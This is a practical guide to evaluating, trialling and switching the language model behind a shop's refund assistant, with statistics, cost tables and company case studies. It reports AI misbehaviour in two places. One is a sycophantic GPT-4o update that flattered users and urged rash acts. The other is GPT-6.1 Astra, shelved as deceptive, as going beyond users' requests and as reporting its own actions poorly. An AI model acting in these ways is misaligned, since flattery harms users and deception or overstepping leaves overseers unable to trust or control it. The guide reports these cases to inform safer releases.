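A team can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by starting with a few people who know what to look for, then adding ordinary users if those people find nothing serious. The group sizes and durations below are rough guesses for the refund assistant.

| Trial | Who takes part | How long | What the shop records | What stops it |
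|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Three to five experienced refund staff | One or two days | Transcripts, and notes on anything that seems wrong | A blocking failure |
| Staff use | 20 to 50 employees from other departments | One or two weeks | Transcripts, reported problems and tool errors | A blocking failure, or a fault that keeps people from finishing |
| Invited users | 50 to 200 customers who volunteer | Two to four weeks | The same, plus the outcome of each request and a short survey | A blocking failure, or staff having to step in more than an agreed number of times |
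| Small A/B test | 5–10% of customers, chosen at random | At least two weeks | What customers in both groups do, and what happens to their orders | A blocking failure, or a clear rise in complaints or requests for staff |

Experts can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for. They should spend part of the time on a list of known worries, such as whether a customer can talk the assistant into a refund after the deadline, and the rest however they like. It helps if they use both the candidate and the current model without knowing which is which. When something bothers them, they should mark the exact message, because a general complaint is hard to investigate later.

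**Staff use.** Cursor has its employees use each new model before launch. They resemble Cursor's customers because they are programmers who need a coding tool for their work. The shop's employees are less like its customers, because they know the refund policy and aren't trying to return a broken kettle. Warehouse staff will probably write more like customers than the refund team will. Employees who try the model should use test orders.

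If the shop invites users to try the candidate, someone can watch each conversation and approve each refund before the money moves. Doctors in Boston did something similar when 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. They monitored the conversations in real time, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The researchers had decided in advance which safety concerns would justify halting a conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to halt one, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of halts could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved the appointments. Volunteers also tend to be more patient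 and more interested in AI than other customers.

In an A/B test, the shop should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a model, so that a customer who returns the next day gets the same one. Heule and Katz found that after a switch in the middle of a conversation, the new model has to work from a history that a different model wrote and may try to call tools it doesn't have.

The shop also needs a way to switch models quickly. GitHub used a proxy server to send its offline tests to different models, and the photo-editing company Photoroom has a similar arrangement for live users. Andres explains in *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* that Photoroom's software looks up which model to use each time a request arrives, so a product manager can withdraw a bad candidate immediately. The lookup typically adds 20 milliseconds.

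Each of Photoroom's settings also specifies a fallback model from another provider, because 0.1% to 1% of requests fail even when a provider's service is running. The fallback handles less than 1–2% of requests, so Andres usually ignores it when he compares models. The refund assistant should record which model wrote each reply, or the shop might blame the candidate for a bad refund that the fallback issued.

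### How long the A/B test has to run

Suppose 9% of customers now ask for a member of staff, and the shop wants to notice if the candidate raises this to 11%. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of candidate conversations it needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)/r) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the incumbent's rate, p₁ is the candidate's, and *r* is the number of incumbent conversations for each candidate conversation. If the candidate gets a tenth of the traffic, *r* is 9 and *n* is about 2,100. At 1,000 candidate conversations a week, the test takes just over two weeks.

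Only about 50 of those 1,000 conversations concern refunds. To detect the same change among refund customers, the shop would have to run the test for 42 weeks, or 14 weeks if it split refund traffic evenly between the models. The provider may have released another model by then. The shop can therefore use an A/B test of this size to learn how customers in general react, but it has to rely on journey tests and on people reading transcripts to find most refund faults.

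The shop should decide in advance when the trial will end, as with the side-by-side comparison. Blocking failures are an exception, so someone should check for them every day. The shop should require much stronger evidence to stop early because of a rise in complaints than it would require at the end.

### What people's behaviour reveals

Many customers never leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical. What people do next can be more informative.

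Cursor measures a Keep Rate, the share of its assistant's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods. If the assistant writes 100 lines and the user deletes or rewrites 20 of them, the Keep Rate is 80%. Heule and Katz treat a low rate as a sign that people had to repair the work. The measure is imperfect because a developer can delete good code after a change of plan, or keep bad code because nobody has noticed the bug. In an A/B test, changes of plan should affect both groups equally, so they have little effect on the comparison. Unnoticed bugs are a bigger problem if the candidate's bugs are harder to spot than the current model's.

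Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of whether the assistant did its job. It probably did if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error trace. Heule and Katz don't publish figures for either measure, but they say they dropped the idea of using a more expensive model to summarise long conversations because it made almost no difference to quality in such tests.

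Cursor's engineers set alerts for failed tool calls to catch faults after release. They compare each failure rate with the usual rate for that tool and model, because models make different mistakes. The shop would also need to allow for these differences during a trial. A candidate that often tries a wrong order number and then corrects itself may do less harm than one that rarely fails but gives up when it does.

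Photoroom's measures include the share of users who export a finished picture, how long they take, how many start paying and whether they come back to export more. Andres reports that more people usually pay when a model does 90% of the job three times as fast, though he gives no figures to support this.

A company should be careful with measures of its own income. If the shop judged its assistant by how little money went out in refunds, it would favour a candidate that wrongly refused them. The measures below would suit the shop better, though each can mislead.

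| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who contact the shop again about the same order within seven days | The first conversation didn't solve the problem | People who gave up don't come back either |
| Customers who ask for a member of staff | The assistant is frustrating people | Some requests ought to go to staff |
| Refunds that staff reverse within 14 days | The assistant paid the wrong person or amount | Staff may never look at small refunds |
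| Ratings after the conversation | People dislike the tone or the outcome | Customers are happy to get refunds that break the policy |

A reviewer should check a random sample of each model's refunds and refusals against the order records, without knowing which model made each decision.

### How offline scores and experiments fit together

Spotify uses offline tests to discard weak ideas before they reach users, and A/B tests to measure the effects of the rest. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* takes this approach from Schultzberg and Ottens (2024). An offline test can show that a reply meets a standard such as relevance or coherence, but not that people who get such replies are better off.

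Most ideas that reach an experiment still don't succeed. About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company adopting an improvement. Teams also roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch, to avoid harming something they weren't trying to change. For example, sessions might get shorter, the app crash more often, or fewer users return. Spotify reports that offline tests had not detected these problems.

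Spotify's figures are a good reason to measure more than what the candidate is supposed to improve, though they cover its experiments in general and so don't predict how often a change of language model would go wrong. If the shop switches models to get friendlier replies, it should also watch refund errors, response times and repeat contacts.

Offline tests can also lead a team to reject a good model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the coding company Qodo saw no improvement in its tests, but Spotify said the model had become much better at longer tasks.

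Spotify's remedy is to also run its model graders on conversations from the A/B test. If the grader gives higher scores to the version that did worse with users, it is probably rewarding something users don't care about. Each experiment gives the shop only one such comparison, so it will need several upgrades to learn how far it can trust its grader.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a bad update to ChatGPT in April 2025 despite good test scores and a good A/B result.

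The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to try too hard to please. As well as flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

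The update went through OpenAI's usual review. If a model might be especially capable, OpenAI also tests it for catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons, and has people try to make it misbehave.

| Review stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result | What the stage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No test used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
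| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't on the list, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Didn't stop the release | Too much agreement can harm a user who means no harm |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | The measures didn't separate useful replies from pleasing ones |

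The update had good results, but a few testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI decided to release it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

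The A/B test measured whether people approved of a reply when they read it. Someone who wants to quit a job in anger may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls the plan brave. Any harm comes later, and the person may never connect it with the chatbot. A longer test would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured something other than approval.

The A/B test was also circular, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test. A model trained to get high ratings will probably get them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better in any other way. The shop would make the same mistake if it tuned its refund prompt to get high customer ratings and then used those ratings to choose a model. A candidate that granted refunds after the 30-day limit could easily get the highest ratings.

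After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

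### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI now tests models before its own staff use them. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and monitoring of the model's full runs, including its reasoning. Alignment here means roughly that a model does what people intend and is honest about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. These precautions make sense for a model that can act on a company's systems, because it can do damage before any customer sees it.

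On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

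OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour, in line with a promise it made in 2025. But Astra did badly on formal tests, whereas the GPT-4o update did well on them and only the testers had doubts. We can't tell from the Astra decision whether OpenAI would now hold back a model with good scores because its testers were uneasy.

### When testers are uneasy but the scores are good

If testers are uneasy about the model, the team can reasonably delay the release to find out what they noticed. It should then use a new test to decide whether to release the model.

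Suppose one of the shop's refund staff says the candidate "gives in too easily". The shop asks her for the conversations that gave her this impression, then writes 50 cases in which the customer isn't entitled to a refund but asks for one three times. The incumbent wrongly pays in two cases and the candidate in nine. Both pay in one of the same cases, so the candidate alone fails eight and the incumbent alone fails one. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04, which is reasonable evidence of a real regression. Customers might still have rated the candidate higher, since people who get an undeserved refund are usually pleased.

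If OpenAI had followed this rule, it would have asked its testers which replies felt wrong. It might then have compared how often the old and new versions praised a bad plan. This would have delayed the update, but releasing it and rolling it back took most of a week anyway and affected ChatGPT's users.

But testers' impressions shouldn't decide the matter alone. Even in this case, the testers didn't clearly identify the problem, and engineers can't tell what to fix from "slightly off". People who have used the incumbent every day for a year may dislike a candidate just because it is different. A handful of testers will probably never see a fault that occurs once in 500 conversations. The weak connection between clinicians' and patients' ratings in Tan's trial suggests that experts don't necessarily notice what matters to users.

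The public record probably makes testers look more reliable than they are. A company has a reason to explain itself when it ignores a warning and the release goes badly, but little reason to write about a two-week delay over a worry that came to nothing. To find out how good its own testers are, the shop can write down their concerns before each release and check later which ones were right.

Sometimes the new test finds nothing but the testers are still uneasy. If they fear a problem on the blocking list, the shop should keep looking before it exposes any customers to the new model. Otherwise it can start a small A/B test that tracks their concern, for example by measuring the share of refunds that break the policy, and have the same testers read 50 live conversations from each model after the first week.

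## Making the choice under limits of cost, speed and region

For every candidate, the shop now has a list of failures, an interval for each journey, a cost and a response time. These results rarely all favour the same model, so the shop needs a rule for combining them.

### Three steps instead of one score

A workable rule has three steps:

1. Drop any candidate that fails a fixed requirement. For the refund assistant, the requirements could be no confirmed blocking failure, tool calls the harness can read, replies within ten seconds, hosting in the regions where the shop must keep its customers' data, and at least a year until retirement.
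2. Apply the "not worse than" rule to each critical journey, and drop any candidate whose interval allows a bigger loss than the shop accepts.
3. Choose among the remaining candidates on cost, speed, tone and anything else the shop cares about.

Dropbox uses a similar order for Dash, its tool for searching a company's files. According to *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025), a change fails outright if answers lack citations. The change must also stay within numerical limits, such as 95% of replies arriving within five seconds. Dropbox tracks scores for tone and formatting but doesn't block a change because of them.

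A team could instead weight the results and add them up. The table shows how this can go wrong. Its last measure is the share of refund requests from unverified customers that the assistant correctly refused.

| Measure | Weight | Incumbent | Candidate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome on refund cases | 40% | 88 | 94 |
| Tone | 20% | 70 | 80 |
| Speed | 20% | 60 | 75 |
| Refusals to unverified customers | 20% | 100 | 98 |
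| Weighted score | | 81.2 | 88.2 |

Candidate A wins by seven points, although it refunded an unverified customer in one of 50 cases, which lowered its score by only 0.4 points. The shop gets about 20 such requests a week, so a true failure rate of 2% would mean about 20 refunds a year to the wrong people. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the incumbent would outscore Candidate A only if the last measure had more than 82% of the total weight.

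A weighted score does less harm in the third step, when the shop could live with any of the models that are left.

### What a completed task costs

Providers usually charge by the token, but two models with the same token price can cost very different amounts to use. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI engineering at the software company Notion, describes in *Notion's Token Town* (2026) an upgrade that kept the old price per token but used three times as many output tokens. She also describes a new model that cost 40% more than its predecessor, which the provider was about to retire.

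A model with a high token price can also produce a low bill if it uses few tokens. In a pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, the high-priced Claude Opus models used only about 700 tokens per answer, while the low-priced Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent used more than 10,000. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

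The shop should therefore measure the cost of a completed refund, including retries and the staff time spent fixing failures. Suppose candidates B and C have both passed the first two steps. When a run fails, the harness retries it once. If the retry also fails, a staff member finishes the refund, which takes ten minutes and costs $4.

| Per 100 refunds | Candidate B (2 cents a run) | Candidate C (5 cents a run) |
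|---|---|---|
| First runs | 100 runs, $2.00 | 100 runs, $5.00 |
| Second runs | 20 runs, $0.40 | 8 runs, $0.40 |
| Refunds that staff finish | 12 refunds, $48.00 | 5 refunds, $20.00 |
| Total | $50.40 | $25.40 |
| Cost per completed refund | $0.50 | $0.25 |

C costs more than twice as much as B per run but half as much per completed refund. B would be cheaper only if staff could finish a refund for less than about 43 cents. A shop could also add the cost of checking each run and a share of its fixed costs, as *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) suggests. The harness should retry only after confirming that no money has moved, or a customer may get two refunds.

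*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs on 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. The study ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task and checked the final records. Its cost per success includes the money spent on failed runs.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Successful runs | Cost per success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
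|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10.00 | 61.9% | $0.13 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | $7.50 | 65.4% | $0.13 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25.00 | 58.3% | $0.29 | 231 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25.00 | 66.5% | $0.48 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.08 | 43.3% | $0.51 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.25 | 5.7% | $0.99 | 0 |
| o3-pro | $80.00 | 19.3% | $18.80 | 4 |

Output from Qwen3.5-9B is priced at a fortieth of output from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Qwen succeeded so rarely that each success cost nearly eight times as much as one from Sol.

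The choice between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 depends on how much a failure costs. Opus cost about 23 cents more per run and succeeded 1.1 percentage points more often. If staff repair every failed run, Opus is cheaper overall only when a repair costs more than about $20. Opus and GPT-6 Astra were also much more consistent than GPT-5.4. Astra succeeded on fewer runs than GPT-5.4 but passed 231 tasks every time, compared with GPT-5.4's 128. Consistency is useful because a team can assign staff the tasks that a model always fails.

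Li and colleagues estimated costs from token counts and the cheapest suitable public prices on 20 September 2026, so a company with a negotiated discount would have different costs. Their consistency figures don't fully agree. The count of 128 tasks is 25% of the total, but elsewhere they report a 31% chance that GPT-5.4 passes all 20 runs.

### Putting a price on mistakes and delays

So far the example assumes that someone notices every failure. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to include the rest. They convert everything into dollars and pick the model with the lowest expected cost per request:

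expected cost = model cost + (price of a second × seconds) + (price of an error × error rate) + (price of no answer × rate of no answer)

The price of an error is what the shop would pay to avoid it. Suppose C makes an unnoticed mistake in 2% of refunds and B in 1%. C's advantage of 25 cents per refund disappears if such a mistake costs the shop more than $25 on average. A needless $30 refund for the toaster exceeds that, so the choice is closer than it appeared in the first table.

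Companies seldom know these prices exactly. Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of them, since the same model is often best across most of the range. They also show how to estimate a price, using medical diagnosis as an example. They take a malpractice payout of $500,000 and calculate that about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. That figure covers the cost to the doctor's insurer, but the harm to the patient could be far greater.

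Delay can matter as much as accuracy. When Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on hard mathematics problems, the reasoning models were worth their extra cost if a mistake cost more than one cent. When a minute of waiting cost $10, that threshold rose to $10.

They conclude that companies should usually use the most powerful model available, because mistakes tend to cost more than the model does. Li and colleagues' figures support this reasoning, but also show that the most expensive model can be a poor choice for the job, so a team still has to find out which model performs best on its own tasks.

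Even a careful estimate of what the assistant's errors would cost doesn't replace the fixed requirements, because the shop has no good estimate of how much it would lose if thieves learned that the assistant pays unverified customers.

### How Verint chose its models

Casey and colleagues described in April 2026 how Verint chose a new model under limits of cost, speed and region. Verint's system for answering questions from a company's documents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement. Eleven candidates had passed the internal checks, but Verint ruled out two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because of the XML format.

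To compare the rest, the team needed a language model to grade answers, so it tested five graders on answers that people had already marked. Three came from RAGAS, a public toolkit for testing systems of this kind, and did badly on Verint's questions. The toolkit's correctness grader accepted 76% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones. The RAGAS relevance grader accepted 81% of both, so it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Verint's first grader compared each answer with a reference answer, and accepted 86% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Verint's second grader compared each answer with the source text and did best, accepting 91% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones.

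These rates are based on very few answers. On Verint's own set, the second grader accepted 37 of 40 right answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. Because the set has only 14 wrong answers, the grader's true rate of accepting wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one document, it accepted 52 of 58 right answers and none of the 8 wrong ones.

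The team used a Bayesian simulation to allow for this uncertainty. In each round, the simulation picks a plausible pair of error rates for the grader, works out how likely each answer is to be right given the grader's mark, and then picks a plausible difference between the two models. The interval covers the middle 90% of the results. The table shows the estimated gain over Claude 3 Haiku in percentage points.

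| Model | Gain on Verint's questions | Gain on HotpotQA | What Verint did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped for correctness |
| Nova Lite | 0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | 2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Dropped for correctness |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped for correctness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped for speed |
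| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | Dropped for style |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Passed over |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | 6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Passed over |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | 5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Passed over |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for files |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen for everything else |

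Verint didn't quite follow its written rule, which eliminates a model for a measurable decrease in correctness. Only Nova Micro had such a decrease, but the team also dropped Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B because it couldn't show that they were better than the incumbent. Both would have passed a "not worse than" test on correctness that accepted a loss of five points. But Nova Lite answered "I don't know" to 10.5% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.5% for the incumbent. Gemma did so less often than the incumbent on both sets, so Verint may have rejected a usable model.

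Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a median of 1.89 seconds to answer Verint's questions, compared with 1.06 seconds for the incumbent. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode was ruled out because it made poorly formatted answers to those questions more common, which left five models.

| Model | Price tier | Median response time | Non-US regions, out of four | Takes files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | High | 1.10 s | 1 | Yes |
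| Nova Pro | High | 0.47 s | 2 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite | Middle | 0.59 s | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Low | 0.62 s | 4 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Middle | 1.11 s | 1 | No |

Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it cost more than the incumbent and was available in only one of the four regions. Qwen3-32B was the cheapest finalist and the only one available in all four. On Verint's questions, its estimated gain was only three points smaller than Haiku's, and the intervals overlapped widely. Verint then needed a second model for files, and Nova 2 Lite was the cheapest that could accept them.

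This pair covers all four regions for text questions but not for files. Casey and colleagues write that it offers full regional coverage, but their own table shows the gap. Nova 2 Lite is available in only one region. Haiku or Nova Pro could process files in a second, but the only finalist in the other two is Qwen3-32B, which can't take files.

### Rewritten prompts at Verint

The team then tried to improve the finalists by changing the prompt, and reported the results for Nova 2 Lite. Putting key instructions in capitals raised estimated correctness by 2.6 points on Verint's questions and 1.7 on HotpotQA, but both intervals included zero. Amazon's prompt optimiser raised it by 2.5 points on Verint's questions and lowered it by 3.3 on HotpotQA.

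A prompt produced with a research tool called MIPROv2 gave the largest gain, eight points on Verint's questions (interval 3.0 to 13.7), but made no clear difference on HotpotQA. It also raised the share of "I don't know" answers on Verint's questions from 2.1% to 7.5%. The team had trained the tool on examples in which half of the source texts didn't match the question, so the training rewarded refusals. Casey and colleagues kept the old prompt and concluded that no rewrite gave a significant improvement. That conclusion is too strong for the Verint result alone but fair for the two test sets together.

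### How far to trust Verint's result

Verint had good evidence that Qwen3-32B was no worse than Claude 3 Haiku, because the gain appeared on both test sets and was well above zero. It had much weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the finalists.

The test sets were small, with 200 HotpotQA questions and, according to the paper, 51 of Verint's own. But the reported percentages, such as 1.06%, 2.13% and 11.7%, match 1, 2 and 11 answers out of 94, not 51. The team also discarded a third set because its hand-marked sample contained too few wrong answers to calibrate the grader.

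Three assessors marked the sample together and agreed on rules as they went. This made their marks consistent, but meant nobody measured how often independent assessors would agree. In one early case, a customer asked how soon a bank would respond to a missing withdrawal. One assessor accepted an answer that gave only the date of the provisional refund, while the other two also wanted the 45-day limit for the investigation. In another case, an assessor misread the source and accepted a wrong answer.

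The simulation also pulls the models' scores closer together because, before accounting for the grader's mark, it assumes every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, whichever model wrote it. At the grader's average error rates, a 10-point difference in marks becomes an estimated difference of about 6 points, while the usual correction for grader errors would make it about 19. The models' order should stay the same, but the real gains and losses could be larger than the table shows.

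The grader was Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two Claude candidates came first and second on both test sets. They may have been the best, or the grader may have scored answers like its own too highly. The team assumed the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every model, but didn't test this.

All the questions were in English, although the product supports several languages. For the other languages, Verint relied on how many languages the models were trained on and on published translation results. A team in this position should have native speakers mark at least 50 answers in each important language before switching customers who use that language to the new model.

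### Splitting traffic by task

Verint split its traffic between models because no single model could do everything, while Notion does so to save money and time. Sachs gives three examples in *Speed, Structure, and Smarts*. Notion sends the writing of product specifications to a model that reasons well and keeps a consistent voice. It sends questions about past decisions to a model that can take in a lot of text at once. For filling in fields in a project tracker, it uses small models that it has trained further for the job, which halved response times and improved the output.

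Users can pick a model themselves, but about 75% of Notion's traffic goes through a setting called "auto", in which Notion picks. Sachs explains in Latent Space's interview *Notion's Token Town* (April 2026) that most of the tasks sent to auto don't need the strongest model. Notion couldn't update the setting as often as it does without automated tests. It changes the model every two to three weeks according to ZenML's *Strategic Model Management and Multi-Provider Optimization at Scale* (2026), or every three to four according to Conffab's *Token Town (why compute strategy is product strategy)*.

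A small model doesn't always save money on an easy task. According to ZenML's summary, Sachs warns that small models from the big providers can fail and retry so often that they cost as much as larger ones. Sachs also attributes only about 60% of the cost a company can control to the choice of model, and the rest to how the harness stores and reuses text. Sachs gives no data to support these claims, and Notion sells a product whose appeal depends partly on offering many models.

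The refund assistant could send delivery questions to a cheap model and refunds to a stronger one. This requires a router to recognise refund requests, and it will make mistakes. If it misses 5% of these requests, the cheap model will get about 25 refund conversations a week. The safest arrangement is to give the cheap model no refund tool, so that it has to pass those customers to the stronger model. Switching models mid-conversation also adds cost, because the new model must read the whole history at full price. The journey tests should therefore include customers who start by asking about a delivery and end by asking for a refund.

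Another way to split traffic is a *cascade*, in which a small model answers first and passes the request to a larger one if its confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that the large model alone usually did better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. A small model often has high confidence in wrong answers, so those requests never reach the larger model. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model alone even when a mistake cost up to $10,000, because Llama's confidence was a good guide to its errors. A team that wants a cascade should test how well the first model's confidence predicts its mistakes.

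Each extra model needs its own prompt, tests and replacement plan. For a shop with 10,000 conversations a week, saving two cents on each would be worth $200 a week, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, the same saving would be worth about $106,000 a month.

### Release conditions and a decision-maker

*Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes how Airbnb's teams make decisions like these. The teams write down what they want to improve and what must be true before release. They prefer three to five well-checked model graders to 20 or 30 noisy ones. They appoint one person to make the final decision when people disagree about what counts as good behaviour.

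Airbnb doesn't report how much these rules help, and its worked example is fictional. But without a named decision-maker, a team can keep arguing about one strange transcript until the incumbent model is retired. For the refund assistant, the head of customer service would be a better choice than the engineer who spent three weeks tuning the candidate. The decision-maker can judge an unclear case or choose between B and C, but shouldn't be able to waive a blocking failure because the launch date is close.

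Airbnb's teams also change one thing at a time, first the prompt and then the model, which makes it easier to find out what caused a change in results. Choosing a model this way is risky, though, because a prompt tuned on one model can make a better model look worse, as Yu and colleagues found with their two grading prompts.

The conditions should cover each user journey separately. In the Latent Space interview, Sachs says a new Notion feature must pass 80% or 90% of the user journeys in its launch tests. On its own, a pass mark like that would allow a model whose failures were all refunds to thieves.

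The shop can record the decision on one page, with the conditions, the results, any exceptions and the name of the person who decided, because it will need the page again in a year.

### Releasing the chosen model

Before release, the shop should keep the exact versions of the model, prompt and harness it tested, along with the same reasoning effort and hosting service. It should use a dated model name if the provider offers one. Sachs told Latent Space that Notion sometimes sees different quality from supposedly the same model on different hosting services. Dropbox records the prompt, the model and the version of its search step with every test so that engineers can repeat it.

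The shop can then increase the candidate's share of traffic in stages.

| Stage | Traffic | Time | Conversations | Refund conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | All of it, but customers see only the incumbent's replies | 3 days | 4,300 | 215 |
| First customers | 5% | 1 week | 500 | 25 |
| A/B test | 10% | 15 days | 2,100 | 105 |
| Half | 50% | 1 week | 5,000 | 250 |
| Everyone | 100% | – | – | – |

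With copied traffic, the candidate receives a copy of each real request, and the shop stores its reply without showing it to anyone. The shop can then see unreadable tool calls, slow replies at busy times and the true cost per conversation. If all 4,300 conversations produce readable tool calls, the true failure rate is probably below 0.07%. The candidate's tools must run in the sandbox, or the customer could get one refund from each model. As with recorded conversations, the method is less useful after the first reply. The shop pays for two models during this stage, and must check that it is allowed to send customers' data to the second provider.

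**Stop conditions.** One confirmed blocking failure should return all traffic to the incumbent at once. For other problems, the shop needs limits that would rarely be reached by chance. At 5% of traffic, the candidate gets about 71 conversations a day. If its tool calls were unreadable as often as the incumbent's, say in 0.2% of conversations, it would have three such failures in a day less than once in 2,000 days, so three is a sensible daily limit. The shop can set similar limits for response time and cost. Dropbox scores a sample of live traffic and watches the results over the past hour, six hours and 24 hours, but the shop would learn little from an hourly figure because the candidate gets only about three conversations an hour.

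If the shop switches back to the old model, it also has to restore the old prompt and tool settings, because the candidate's prompt may not suit the old model. The shop should practise the switch with real traffic during the first week, and time it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o after its bad update, and a shop that is paying out wrong refunds can't wait that long. Conversations in progress can finish on the candidate if the problem is minor, but should go to staff after a blocking failure. Switching back doesn't recover money, so someone also has to check the refunds the candidate already made.

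After the full release, the shop should keep sampling conversations. In Airbnb's example, a team checks 5% of live traffic every day with code and model graders, and a product manager reviews the flagged replies each week. Each new kind of failure becomes a test case for the next upgrade.

### When the incumbent is about to disappear

The four stages before full release take 32 days. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old model, and the shop wants to keep that model available for two weeks after the full switch, the shop has only 14 days to shortlist, tune and test a replacement. Few teams can do that from scratch, so it helps to test new candidates before a retirement notice arrives.

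A shop that is running late can shorten the A/B test and skip the 50% stage. It should keep the journey tests and the copied traffic, because they are quick and find the most damaging failures.

Once the provider retires the incumbent, using a switch that still points to it will take the assistant offline. Before that date, the shop should point the switch to the runner-up, with the prompt the team tuned for it, and practise switching again. The runner-up must have passed the same requirements and journey tests as the chosen model. It should preferably come from another provider, so that one company's outage can't stop both.

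The retiring model may also stay available longer on another cloud platform. The shop can move there to gain time, but it should rerun its journey tests on that platform first.

If neither the chosen model nor the runner-up is safe enough for refunds, the shop can run the assistant without its refund tool. Staff would then handle the refund conversations, which would take about 83 hours a week at ten minutes each, so the shop should arrange extra staffing before the retirement date.
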